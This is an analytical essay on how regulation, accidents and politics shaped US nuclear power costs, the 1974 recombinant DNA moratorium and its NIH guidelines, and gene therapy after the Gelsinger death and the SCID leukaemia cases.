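Orders for US reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so neither the accident nor the rules that followed it can have caused the collapse. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before the accident.

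Nordhaus, writing for the Breakthrough Institute, replies that regulation could still have raised costs before 1979, because costs also rose after an earlier round of rules that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971. This is a good reply on costs, but it explains the fall in reactor orders less well. Orders rose after the ruling and peaked in 1973, at about 40, so utilities were still eager to build under the new environmental rules. Orders collapsed after the oil shock, when demand slowed. Nordhaus associates the ruling with a cost increase of about 25%, which is also small compared with the total rise.

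Koomey and Hultman add that Three Mile Island very likely made reactors already under construction slower and more expensive to build. They consider it much less likely that utilities would have ordered new reactors in the early 1980s without the accident, given how much spare capacity they had.

### What other countries did differently

This comparison can show whether licensing inevitably leads to costs like those in the US, but not what would happen without rules, because every country in it regulates its reactors.

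*Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) compares construction times because the cost figures are less reliable. The world average is 7.4 years. Japan averaged 4.7 years, and its times fell slightly between the 1970s and the 1990s. France took 6.2 years for plants begun before 1980 and 9.0 years for those begun later.

One difference between France and the US was who built the plants. France had a single reactor supplier and a single state-owned utility, which designed its own plants. In the US, four suppliers sold reactors, and about twenty engineering firms adapted them to each utility's wishes. Benson cites research by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel on the two countries, which implies a learning rate of 10% when the same firm builds the same design again. This is consistent with costs rising even for standard US designs, since two US plants with the same reactor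 could differ in almost everything else.

Nordhaus argues that standardisation often results from state ownership and doesn't guarantee stable costs. French costs rose with each new series of reactors, and British costs rose too. South Korea built nine imported reactors of three designs before settling on its own, and they cost about the same as much of its later standardised fleet. The size of the French increase is disputed. An early study found a learning rate of −38%, but later researchers with better data argued that it had overstated the cost of the newer reactors.

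Countries also differed in when opponents could stop a plant. In Japan, close to half of the attempts to find a site failed, often because of local opposition, and utilities built only where the community had agreed. This may have prevented more plants than US licensing did, but it did so before the utility had spent much money. At Diablo Canyon in California, builders had essentially finished a plant by 1973, but it didn't enter commercial operation until 1985, after major changes to protect it from earthquakes. (The regulators weren't the only problem there. Koomey and Hultman mention a 1981 incident in which reversed pipes virtually disabled the earthquake protection.)

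Benson tested whether strong local governments slow construction in general. A one-standard-deviation increase in political decentralisation was associated with about eight more months of construction, but the association lost statistical significance when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Technical differences between reactors, or a lack of data, could explain the loss of significance.

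China is now the most striking contrast. *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality* reports that construction costs there fell by half during the 2000s and have been stable since, based on data collected for *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). Chinese companies build a reactor in five to six years, while the two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took 11 years and cost $35 billion. *Why nuclear power plant are so expensive, especially in the West* (Toke) quotes one of the researchers, who credits standard designs, domestic manufacturing and coordinated industrial policy. *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* (Nye) adds steady government policy and cheap loans for state-owned developers.

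None of these explanations requires looser safety rules. The abstract of the journal version, *China reins in the spiralling construction costs of nuclear power* (2025), recommends strengthening regulations, along with domestic supply chains, to make nuclear power more economical. Independently verified Chinese cost data are scarce, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But the experience of these countries suggests that a licensed industry can keep its costs stable if the same organisation repeats a design, borrows cheaply and settles most objections before construction starts. US utilities often had none of these advantages and also faced changing rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rules alone contributed.

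### Did Chernobyl prevent hundreds of reactors?

A much larger estimate of what politics and fear did to nuclear power comes from research on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They calculated how much the yearly growth in each country's number of operating reactors changed after the accident:

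growth = β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + a constant for each country

The estimate of β is −0.301, or about three fewer additional reactors per country every ten years. The fall was 0.696 reactors per country a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and roughly zero in the other 19. After adjusting for national income or for each country's existing trend, growth falls in both groups, but three to four times as much in democracies.

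To explain the difference, Makarin and colleagues looked at lobbying by industries that compete with nuclear power. Campaign donations from US fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, although this estimate is imprecise. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, especially on close votes. There was no such pattern before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to give many more anti-nuclear speeches than their colleagues. They didn't speak more often about health or clean air, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

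This is fairly good evidence that competitors took advantage of the accident. But the researchers go further and estimate how many reactors the world lost:

0.301 reactors × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

One estimate, which extended earlier trends, put the US share of unbuilt plants at 173. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* repeated the estimate's total, saying that the panic after Chernobyl prevented nearly 400 plants.

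The US figure can't be right, because it assumes that growth would have continued without Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues count reactors when they start operating, years after utilities order them. The US fleet was still growing in the early 1980s because builders were finishing reactors ordered before 1974. No US reactor received a construction permit after 1979, so growth had to end when those projects were finished, with or without Chernobyl. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described nuclear power as an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider". To reach 173 extra reactors over 38 years, the US would have needed to open four or five a year, starting with none on order.

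The sharp, immediate drop that the study finds is also hard to explain by a fall in orders after 1986. With lead times of up to 15 years, fewer orders would reduce the number of new reactors mainly in the 1990s. Delays to plants already under construction could reduce the number sooner, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) attributes the slowdown to such delays in democracies. But US builders kept finishing plants. Makarin and colleagues count 90 operating US reactors in 1985, and GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted 110 with operating licences at the end of 1988.

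Chernobyl may well have stopped reactors in other countries and may have made a US revival less likely. But the total of 389 depends on the same assumption of continued growth everywhere, so it doesn't measure the effect of the accident, let alone the effect of regulation.

### The plausible range

Estimates of regulation's share of the increase in plant costs range from about a quarter to most of it. The low estimates, 22% and 30%, cover only some of the ways regulation could have raised costs. The high estimates come from the engineers who compiled the cost accounts. Nobody has measured the share for whole plants from the 1960s to the 1980s, and there may be no single correct number, because new rules and poor management made each other's effects worse.

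The cost of nuclear plants rose from $700 per kilowatt for those begun in 1966–67 to $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. If regulation caused a quarter of that rise, the later plants would have cost about $2,500 per kilowatt without it. Even if regulation caused three quarters, they would have cost about $1,300, nearly double the cost of the earlier plants.

Regulation probably did more to prevent a recovery in reactor orders than to start their decline. Slower demand and expensive borrowing are enough to explain why orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, and GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists both among the main reasons why utilities were cancelling and delaying power plants of all kinds. They explain less well why orders didn't return. By 1989 the Department of Energy expected the country to need new generating capacity by the end of the century, but GAO reported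 that increased costs and strong public opposition stood in the way of new nuclear plants. Regulation had contributed to those costs.

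## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the rules that replaced it

Most of the rules that made US reactors expensive came after utilities had committed to dozens of plants. Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research only about sixteen months after the first successful experiments, before anyone had a product to sell. This makes the case a better test of what early rules can do.

In a typical recombinant DNA experiment of the 1970s, biologists used an enzyme to cut a gene out of the DNA of an animal such as a frog. They used the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. They joined the gene into the ring and put the ring into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the gene too, so a flask soon contained billions of copies, or clones. Sometimes the bacterium also expressed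 the gene, meaning it made the protein that the gene encodes. Bacteria that expressed the human insulin gene could supply insulin for diabetics, who at the time depended on insulin from pigs and cattle.

The choice of bacterium worried people because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer might therefore spread from a laboratory worker to the wider population.

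In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. The teacher of a course she attended contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg's group later joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid but never put the combined DNA into living cells. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) copied recombinant plasmids in bacteria by a method simple enough for many laboratories to use. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy chose Berg to lead a committee.

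### What the Berg letter asked for

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to produce toxins, if those strains didn't already have it, or that combine resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics in a way not found in nature;
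- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not to defer, any plans to join animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. They urged care because the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. Cohen, Boyer and a student of Berg's had already copied frog DNA in this way. Other recombinant DNA work could carry on as before.

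The eleven signatories, including Cohen and Boyer, admitted that the hazards they worried about were possible but had not been demonstrated. They also accepted that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

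Later writers have often described a broader moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general, and Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, refers to a "self-imposed two-year moratorium". Some accounts describe a ban by the National Academy of Sciences, which had no power to impose one. Time's *Doomsday*, an early magazine report, more accurately stated that the committee asked researchers to honour a temporary ban on certain types of experiment.

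Scientists honoured the moratorium. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known violation. Some laboratories may have stopped more than they needed to. Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly later wrote that work there had halted until after the international meeting.

### From the moratorium to federal rules

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The participants agreed that most of the work should proceed behind suitable barriers (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Riskier experiments would need stronger barriers, and the requirements would start high and change as scientists learned more. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The moratorium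 had lasted seven months when NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research, on the day the meeting ended.

For some researchers, however, the restrictions tightened when the moratorium ended. The Berg letter had only urged caution about animal DNA. The Asilomar statement required anyone cloning unsorted DNA from warm-blooded animals to use bacteria and plasmids that had been shown unable to spread outside the laboratory, which biologists were still trying to create. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists only three combinations approved by January 1977. The search for a safe host may therefore have delayed this work longer than the moratorium did.

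NIH published its full guidelines in June 1976. They combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels:

- P1 was ordinary good practice for handling microbes.
- P2 and P3 added equipment such as safety cabinets and, at the stricter end, rooms at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaks in and not out.
- P4 was an isolated facility like those for the most infectious diseases, where workers change their clothes and shower on the way out.

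Biological containment had three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain that doesn't normally settle in the human gut. EK2 was a strain so weakened that, in laboratory tests, the plasmid's genes survived outside special conditions at most once in 100 million times. EK3 was a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

### The human insulin gene under the NIH guidelines

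Suppose a university team with an NIH grant wants to clone the human insulin gene in early 1977. The team first checks the list of forbidden experiments and finds that cloning the insulin gene isn't on it. The list covers dangerous pathogens, very potent toxins, the release of modified organisms and a few other cases.

The requirements also depended on the source of the DNA. Human DNA counted as primate DNA, which had the strictest requirements because it was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that could affect people. The team could choose P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2. But nobody had yet submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so in practice the team needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

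To find the insulin gene, the team would probably extract messenger RNA from pancreas cells and copy it into DNA, which gives a mixture of many genes. If the team could purify the insulin gene to 99% and show that no harmful genes were present, it could drop one containment level, to P3 with EK2, which many more universities could manage.

Finally, the team needs approvals. A university committee certifies the laboratory, the grant application describes the hazards and precautions, and NIH's reviewers check both. The NIH director must also have certified the particular strain and plasmid.

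The team could have worked with the rat insulin gene under P3 and EK2 even without purifying it. Rat and human insulin do the same job in the body, but a university could study the rat gene in its own labs and had almost nowhere to study the human gene.

NIH enforced these rules through its grants. According to Cook-Deegan, it suspended the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who considered the dangers imaginary, for five months because a required agreement wasn't on file. Investigators later found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded, but the guidelines never became law (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so companies using their own money didn't have to follow them, though they generally did. Cohen said that Stanford, which was patenting the technique, would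 require licensees to comply.

### Cambridge, Congress and the loosening of the rules

The first serious challenge came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an old building with an insect problem. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH announced its guidelines, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. The moratorium covered only P3 and P4 work (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*), and the council later extended it by four months (The Harvard Crimson, *Red Tape and DNA*).

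The council also set up a review board of ordinary citizens. The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and the council made these recommendations law in February 1977. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff and accept oversight by a city biohazards committee. *Send in the Clones* (1978) reports that Harvard's $600,000 laboratory was still a few days from opening in October 1978. By then NIH had relaxed its rules but Cambridge hadn't, so the laboratory might end up with more safety equipment than the federal government required.

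Congress passed none of the sixteen bills that members introduced to regulate the research, although almost everyone had expected it to act. Protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a meeting in Washington in March 1977, and Harvard itself wanted federal control of the standards, largely because of its trouble with Cambridge.

NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1978. One reason was the discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt most genes in animals and plants. Animal cells remove these stretches from the genetic message before making a protein, but bacteria lack the machinery to do so. A bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was therefore unlikely to make anything from it, harmful or not. Also, no one had shown that the feared hazards were real.

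This is the opposite of the regulatory ratchet in nuclear power. The guidelines required a review at least once a year, and NIH could change them without asking Congress. The same flexibility could also have made them easier to tighten. If a laboratory worker had fallen ill from a modified bacterium in 1977, the guidelines might have changed more like reactor rules did after Three Mile Island.

### How much time the field lost

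| Date | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg letter | |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting ends the moratorium | 7 months |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines | 1 year 11 months |
| May 1977 | UCSF team announces that it has cloned the rat insulin gene | 2 years 10 months |
| August 1977 | Bacteria make somatostatin, a human hormone | 3 years 1 month |
| August 1978 | Bacteria make human insulin | 4 years 1 month |
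| 1982 | The FDA approves this insulin as a drug | about 8 years |

Even if each month of the moratorium delayed human insulin by a month, the moratorium would account for only seven of the 49 months between the letter and the first human insulin from bacteria. Stern arrives at two years by counting the whole period until the NIH guidelines as a halt, although the interim rules allowed much work to continue. Most of the four years after 1978 went to raising the yield, building pilot plants and getting FDA approval, none of which had much to do with the moratorium.

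Researchers probably made up some of the lost time. While the riskier experiments were on hold, researchers at Harvard and Cambridge University found ways to read DNA sequences, and the Harvard method cut the time this took by a factor of about ten. Har Gobind Khorana's group at MIT built a working gene from chemicals, a project that took 24 researchers nine years. Keiichi Itakura, a chemist at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, then cut the time to build a gene from years to weeks. These advances would very likely have happened without the moratorium, but a team that had to wait until 1976 started with much better tools than it would have had in 1974.

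The moratorium therefore looks like a one-off delay with some catch-up growth. The dates alone can't prove this, because nobody knows when human insulin would have arrived without the moratorium. Comparing competing teams is more informative, because the rules restricted some of them much more than others.

### The race to make human insulin

Three groups led the race. Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard and a team under William Rutter and Howard Goodman at UCSF copied natural genes from the messenger RNA in cells. Genentech, a company that Boyer co-founded in April 1976, built its genes from chemicals.

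The UCSF team was the first to have trouble with the rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich apparently didn't know at first that approval and certification were different. The team learned of the problem on 4 February, kept working with the clones for several weeks and destroyed them on 19 March. After NIH certified a different plasmid in April, Ullrich repeated the experiment, and the team announced the result on 23 May.

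The rule delayed the team by less than three months, but it had odd effects. According to Cook-Deegan, the plasmid Ullrich had to use the second time was technically inferior and less safe. Because the team finished so soon after the certification, people later questioned whether it had repeated the experiment as it claimed. Twenty years later, lawyers were still arguing over the resulting patent.

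Working with human DNA was much harder because it required a P4 laboratory. In 1978 Gilbert took a small team to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre, for one month. They brought what Gilbert describes in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* as a complete laboratory in a kit. Their starting material had become contaminated while they were preparing to travel, but they discovered this after doing much of the work, too late to start again. Ullrich went to an Eli Lilly laboratory in France, where the rules were slightly looser, and also failed, partly because samples became contaminated on the way.

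Genentech's scientists stayed in California. Boyer had seen the rules derail other projects and didn't want to work in a P4 laboratory, so the company hired Itakura and a City of Hope colleague, Arthur Riggs, to make synthetic genes. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan". They practised on somatostatin, a smaller hormone, and on 24 August 1978 the Genentech team got bacteria to make human insulin.

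It isn't entirely clear why synthetic genes escaped the strict requirements. Stern says the guidelines didn't cover them, but Singer lists no such exemption, and NIH's definition of recombinant DNA included any segments joined outside a cell that could copy themselves in a host. Synthetic genes may have escaped because they were pure and their makers knew the whole sequence, so they didn't risk cloning a hidden virus along with the gene.

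The rules clearly made the race harder for the university teams, but they may not have decided the outcome. Stern thinks that success at Porton Down might at best have brought Gilbert level with Genentech, but still much further from a commercial product. Ullrich would have finished later than Genentech in any case. Contamination can happen anywhere, although at Harvard Gilbert's team could have started again the following week. Diabetics probably lost little or no time, because the team with the fewest restrictions succeeded.

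The loss was greater for the science. Biologists could study natural genes to learn how cells control their genes, but they could learn less from a synthetic gene, which mostly contained what its makers already knew. The natural method also promised to work for more proteins. In The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978), Gilbert argued that artificial genes were practical only for small proteins like insulin. The delay was not long, since researchers had isolated and sequenced the natural human insulin gene by late 1979, about a year after NIH began to relax its rules.

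### A small price for freedom?

Cook-Deegan regards the episode as a "remarkable success". On this view, biologists who restrained themselves early earned enough trust to dissuade Congress from legislating, which left the rules in a form that experts could relax as the evidence improved. A statute passed in 1977 would have been much harder to change. If that is right, the halt was well worth the seven-month delay.

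The sequence of events fits this story, but it doesn't show that restraint kept Congress away. Berg and colleagues also told the public about hazards that few people had heard of. Cambridge imposed its moratorium after both Asilomar and the NIH guidelines, on a laboratory that was designed to comply with them. Perhaps, if biologists had said nothing, Congress would never have considered sixteen bills in the first place. (Or someone else would have raised the alarm, and Congress would have passed one.)

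The precautions set back particular scientists. Mertz gave up an experiment that might have been the first to clone a gene, and Yi points out that the halt on tumour-virus work at Stanford gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. Scientists who needed human or viral DNA faced a moratorium or severe restrictions for about four years, from the Berg letter until NIH relaxed its rules. At a meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had warned that safety precautions would slow cancer research, and argued that even five or ten deaths among researchers might be a small loss compared with the lives the research would save. Berg replied in effect that scientists had no right to take that risk for other people, comparing it to Russian roulette.

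Both readings can be right, because the field as a whole lost months while a few lines of research lost years. The recombinant DNA case is therefore weak evidence that early rules slow a field for long. It is better evidence that early rules can change which methods scientists use and who gets results first.

Other critics think the main harm was to the debate. David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique for weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but decided against it. Commercial interests got little attention either, although Stanford had applied for its patent in November 1974, between the Berg letter and the meeting. Alexander Capron, one of the few non-scientists there, told Michigan Public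 (2025) that worries about the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most people in the room were more excited about getting on with the research.

The organisers kept the agenda narrow for practical reasons, because in three and a half days scientists could agree on air pressure and weakened bacteria but were unlikely to agree on eugenics. Still, the choice meant that people with an interest in the outcome decided which risks counted. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any specific rule. Hurlbut accepts that the model protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but thinks it eventually produced distrust.

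Assessments at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary were mixed. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, wrote that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar. That is generous, because the rules sent two of the three insulin teams abroad. The organisers of an anniversary summit tried to correct the original guest list and agenda. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the summit had more than 300 participants, including social scientists, artists and 60 younger leaders, and five themes. One theme was biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded from the original meeting. Human gene therapy, the other subject he had excluded, came back much sooner, in 1984, when NIH's recombinant DNA committee set up a working group on it.

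## Gene therapy after the deaths and leukaemias in its trials

Researchers who wanted to put genes into patients faced close oversight from the start. In the US they needed permission from the FDA and a review by the NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA research. The field grew quickly anyway. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) records 2 new trials in 1990 and 113 in 1999. Regulators stopped a few dozen trials after the death in 1999 and the leukaemias from 2002, and the yearly number of new trials didn't pass its 1999 peak until 2008.

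### How a virus delivers a gene

A virus reproduces by getting its genes into a cell. To turn a virus into a vector, researchers remove genes it needs to multiply and insert a human gene. The vector still enters cells, but it delivers the human gene instead of making more virus. Doctors can inject the vector into the body, or take cells out, add the gene in a laboratory and put the cells back.

Adenoviruses, which often cause colds, leave the new gene outside the cell's chromosomes, so its effect fades. They also provoke the immune system. Reaching enough of a patient's liver cells takes an enormous number of virus particles, and immune cells may respond to the particles' protein shells by releasing inflammatory chemicals. Removing more of the virus's genes doesn't prevent this, because the virus still needs its shell to enter cells.

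Retroviruses insert the therapeutic gene into a chromosome, so each cell passes it on when it divides. This makes them suitable for blood stem cells, which produce new blood for life. But researchers can't control where the gene lands. The early vectors also kept the virus's enhancers, stretches of DNA that make nearby genes more active. If a vector lands near a gene that promotes growth, its enhancers can switch that gene on and push the cell towards cancer.

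### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

The trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) was for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, in which the liver lacks an enzyme that helps remove ammonia from the blood. Baby boys with none of the enzyme fall into a coma a few days after birth. James Wilson, who led the trial, later described it in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009), an article that grew out of settlement talks with the government. The team recruited adults with mild forms of the disease rather than starting with newborns, because the parents of a dying baby can hardly refuse consent. The adults were nearly healthy and had little to gain.

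The plan had six groups of three volunteers, each group receiving about 3.2 times the dose of the one before, so the last would get roughly 300 times as much as the first. The top dose was a seventeenth of the dose at which an earlier version of the vector had killed monkeys. The newer version was also less toxic in mice, so the team believed the real safety margin was a factor of between 100 and 1,000.

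Most of the first volunteers had nothing worse than fever, flu-like symptoms and temporary changes in their blood tests. A 19-year-old woman received the top dose and recovered. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, received the same dose on 13 September 1999. His immune system reacted severely, his organs failed, and he died 98 hours after the dose. Ten years later, Wilson still could not explain why Gelsinger had reacted differently from the woman.

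The FDA (2002) set out what had gone wrong in a formal notice to Wilson. Under the team's own protocol, one severe (Grade III) reaction should have halted the trial, but it continued after at least three volunteers in the fourth and fifth groups had such reactions, mostly in liver tests. The FDA knew of at least one of these reactions and responded by telling the team to add a volunteer to the fourth group. Wilson had also agreed that any man would be the third person treated in a group, since men with the disease may be more fragile, but Gelsinger was treated second in his. Gelsinger's ammonia level fluctuated around the limit for taking part, and the doctors considered this unimportant.

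The team's reports and consent forms were misleading too. In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's death, the team told the university's ethics board that "all participants have remained well". In October 1998, a monkey given the trial's vector had developed a dangerous clotting disorder, and researchers had put down two others given related vectors. The team treated its next volunteer three weeks later without changing the consent form. Wilson says that the monkey given the trial's vector survived, and that the team thought the results added nothing to earlier ones and could wait for the annual report. Wilson and the university also had a conflict of interest, disclosed in the consent form, because they owned shares in Genovo, a gene therapy company.

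The FDA immediately stopped the trial, which never resumed. In January 2000 the agency halted all human gene therapy research at Penn, where Wilson's institute had been supporting seven trials. That November it began proceedings to bar Wilson from testing experimental drugs on people, a sanction some called "the death penalty" for scientists, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Wilson may lose research ability* (2000). The researchers and institutions eventually settled without admitting wrongdoing, though Wilson later wrote that a number of the allegations had merit.

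The rules that might have saved Gelsinger already existed, and the team had exchanged 86 communications with the FDA before the trial stopped. The main change afterwards was in enforcement. Investigators found that many other gene therapy trials had under-reported harmful reactions, partly because researchers were unsure what they had to tell the NIH committee. The staff of Penn's ethics boards grew from five to 23 between 1999 and 2008.

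### Leukaemia in the trials for immune deficiency

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) can't make the immune cells that fight infection. The standard treatment is a stem cell transplant, which works best when the donor is a close match. In Paris, Alain Fischer's team took stem cells from the boys' own bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene and returned the cells. The treatment worked in nine of ten patients. Maher's *More gene therapy trials halted* notes that many people considered this gene therapy's first unequivocal success.

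Four of the nine developed leukaemia between 31 and 68 months after treatment (Hacein-Bey-Abina, Garrigue and colleagues, *Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1*). Chemotherapy worked in three. A similar trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had one case among its ten patients. *Insertional mutagenesis combined with acquired somatic mutations causes leukemogenesis following gene therapy* (Howe, Mansour and colleagues, 2008) traced it to a single insertion 35,000 DNA letters from LMO2, a gene already known to cause leukaemia when it is overactive. LMO2 was more active in the boy's leukaemia cells than in any of the 104 other childhood leukaemias compared. His leukaemia cells also had several mutations that the vector had not caused. The disease probably needed both the insertion and these other mutations, which would help explain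 why it took years to appear.

A later review, *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches*, counts six leukaemias among the 20 patients in the two trials, one of them fatal. A rate of 30% sounds as if the vector was often dangerous, but the risk in any one cell was tiny. The London boy received 7 million corrected cells per kilogram of body weight, which would be 56 million cells for an infant of 8 kilograms. If each of N cells has a probability p of becoming leukaemic, the patient's risk is

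P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A probability of one in 150 million per cell is then enough to give the infant a 31% chance of leukaemia.

Stopping the trials would also have had a downside. Eighteen of the 20 patients survived, and the alternative for a boy without a well-matched donor was a riskier transplant.

### How long the holds and the slump lasted

A clinical hold is an FDA order that stops a human trial from starting or continuing. After the first French leukaemia, in August 2002, the FDA stopped enrolment in the three US trials that most resembled the French one. On 14 January 2003, in response to the second case, it put 27 trials with several hundred patients on hold, although one of its officials told Pollack (2003), in *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*, that there was no evidence those patients were at risk. Great Ormond Street also paused its trial, and the second case disrupted a German one,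 according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France* (2003).

Within a month of the wide hold, the NIH committee advised that there was too little evidence to stop trials for other diseases (BioWorld, 2003). It recommended limiting gene therapy for X-linked SCID to patients whose transplant had failed or who had no suitable donor. The FDA's own advisers reached a similar view at the end of February, according to *FDA Panel Says Gene Therapy For SCID Should Be Last Resort* (Coghill, 2003). The agency began easing the hold in April.

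The slump was much longer. The table shows the number of new trials worldwide in the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database, whose compilers have revised some of their early figures. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) used the same database up to 2015.

| Year | New trials, as counted in 2004 | New trials, as counted later |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 79 | |
| 1998 | 64 | |
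| 1999 | 113 | 117 |
| 2000 | 94 | |
| 2001 | 96 | |
| 2002 | 76 | |
| 2003 | 53 | 81 |
| 2008 | | 120 |
| 2015 | | 163 |

The early figures make the fall in new trials between 1999 and 2003 look much deeper than it was. They show a drop of more than half, while the later figures show one of about 31%. The early count was incomplete because the compilers depended partly on personal contacts and got no information from the French authorities. Their yearly figures also add up to only 790 of the 918 trials they had found.

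The recovery has no single date either. New trials passed the 1999 peak in 2008, dropped again from 2009 and began a strong rise only after 2012. Between January 2004 and February 2016, the total in the database grew from 918 to 2,335, or roughly 118 trials a year. That is almost exactly the 1999 level, though the estimate is slightly too high because some of the added trials were older ones that the compilers found late. So the field didn't collapse, but the number of new trials a year hardly grew for about a dozen years. Growth then returned, and *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024) reports a total of 3,900 by March 2023, which implies about 220 trials a year since 2016.

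Approved products took longer still. China approved the first, Gendicine, for head and neck cancer in 2003, 14 years after the first human trial in 1989. Europe approved Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, in 2012, 23 years after that trial. The US approved Imlygic, a modified virus for melanoma, in 2015, after 26 years.

### Rules, investors or vectors

Stricter rules can explain some of the fall after 1999, because proper compliance was expensive for universities. At Penn, each research nurse had been handling up to three gene therapy trials, and a quality team of at most seven people had covered seven trials. Once regulators insisted on full records and prompt reports, the same grants would have paid for fewer trials. But the rules don't explain the length of the slump very well. Trials eventually multiplied even though universities kept their larger ethics boards. If rules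 had been the main obstacle, trials should have recovered after the rules were loosened, but there was no obvious loosening before 2008.

Comparing countries doesn't settle whether gene therapy was delayed by immature science or by regulators' caution. Gendicine used an adenovirus, the kind of vector that killed Gelsinger, and China approved it in the year of the FDA's widest hold. A more permissive regulator could evidently get a product to market sooner, though Gendicine never won approval in Europe or the US. Europe and the US had separate regulators but got their first products within three years of each other. Both may have been waiting for better science, or they may have shared the same caution, since the French leukaemias stopped trials in several countries.

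Investor exit is the hardest explanation to test, because good figures for the money and companies that left are scarce. Trial counts are a poor substitute. In January 2004, 84% of all the trials to date were in the earliest stages, and universities could run many of those on grants. A loss of investors would show up mainly in the large, expensive trials that companies need to win approval. These made up only 24 of the 918 trials by 2004, and about 5% of the total by 2016. The low numbers could be due to investors leaving or to a lack of treatments good enough to take further.

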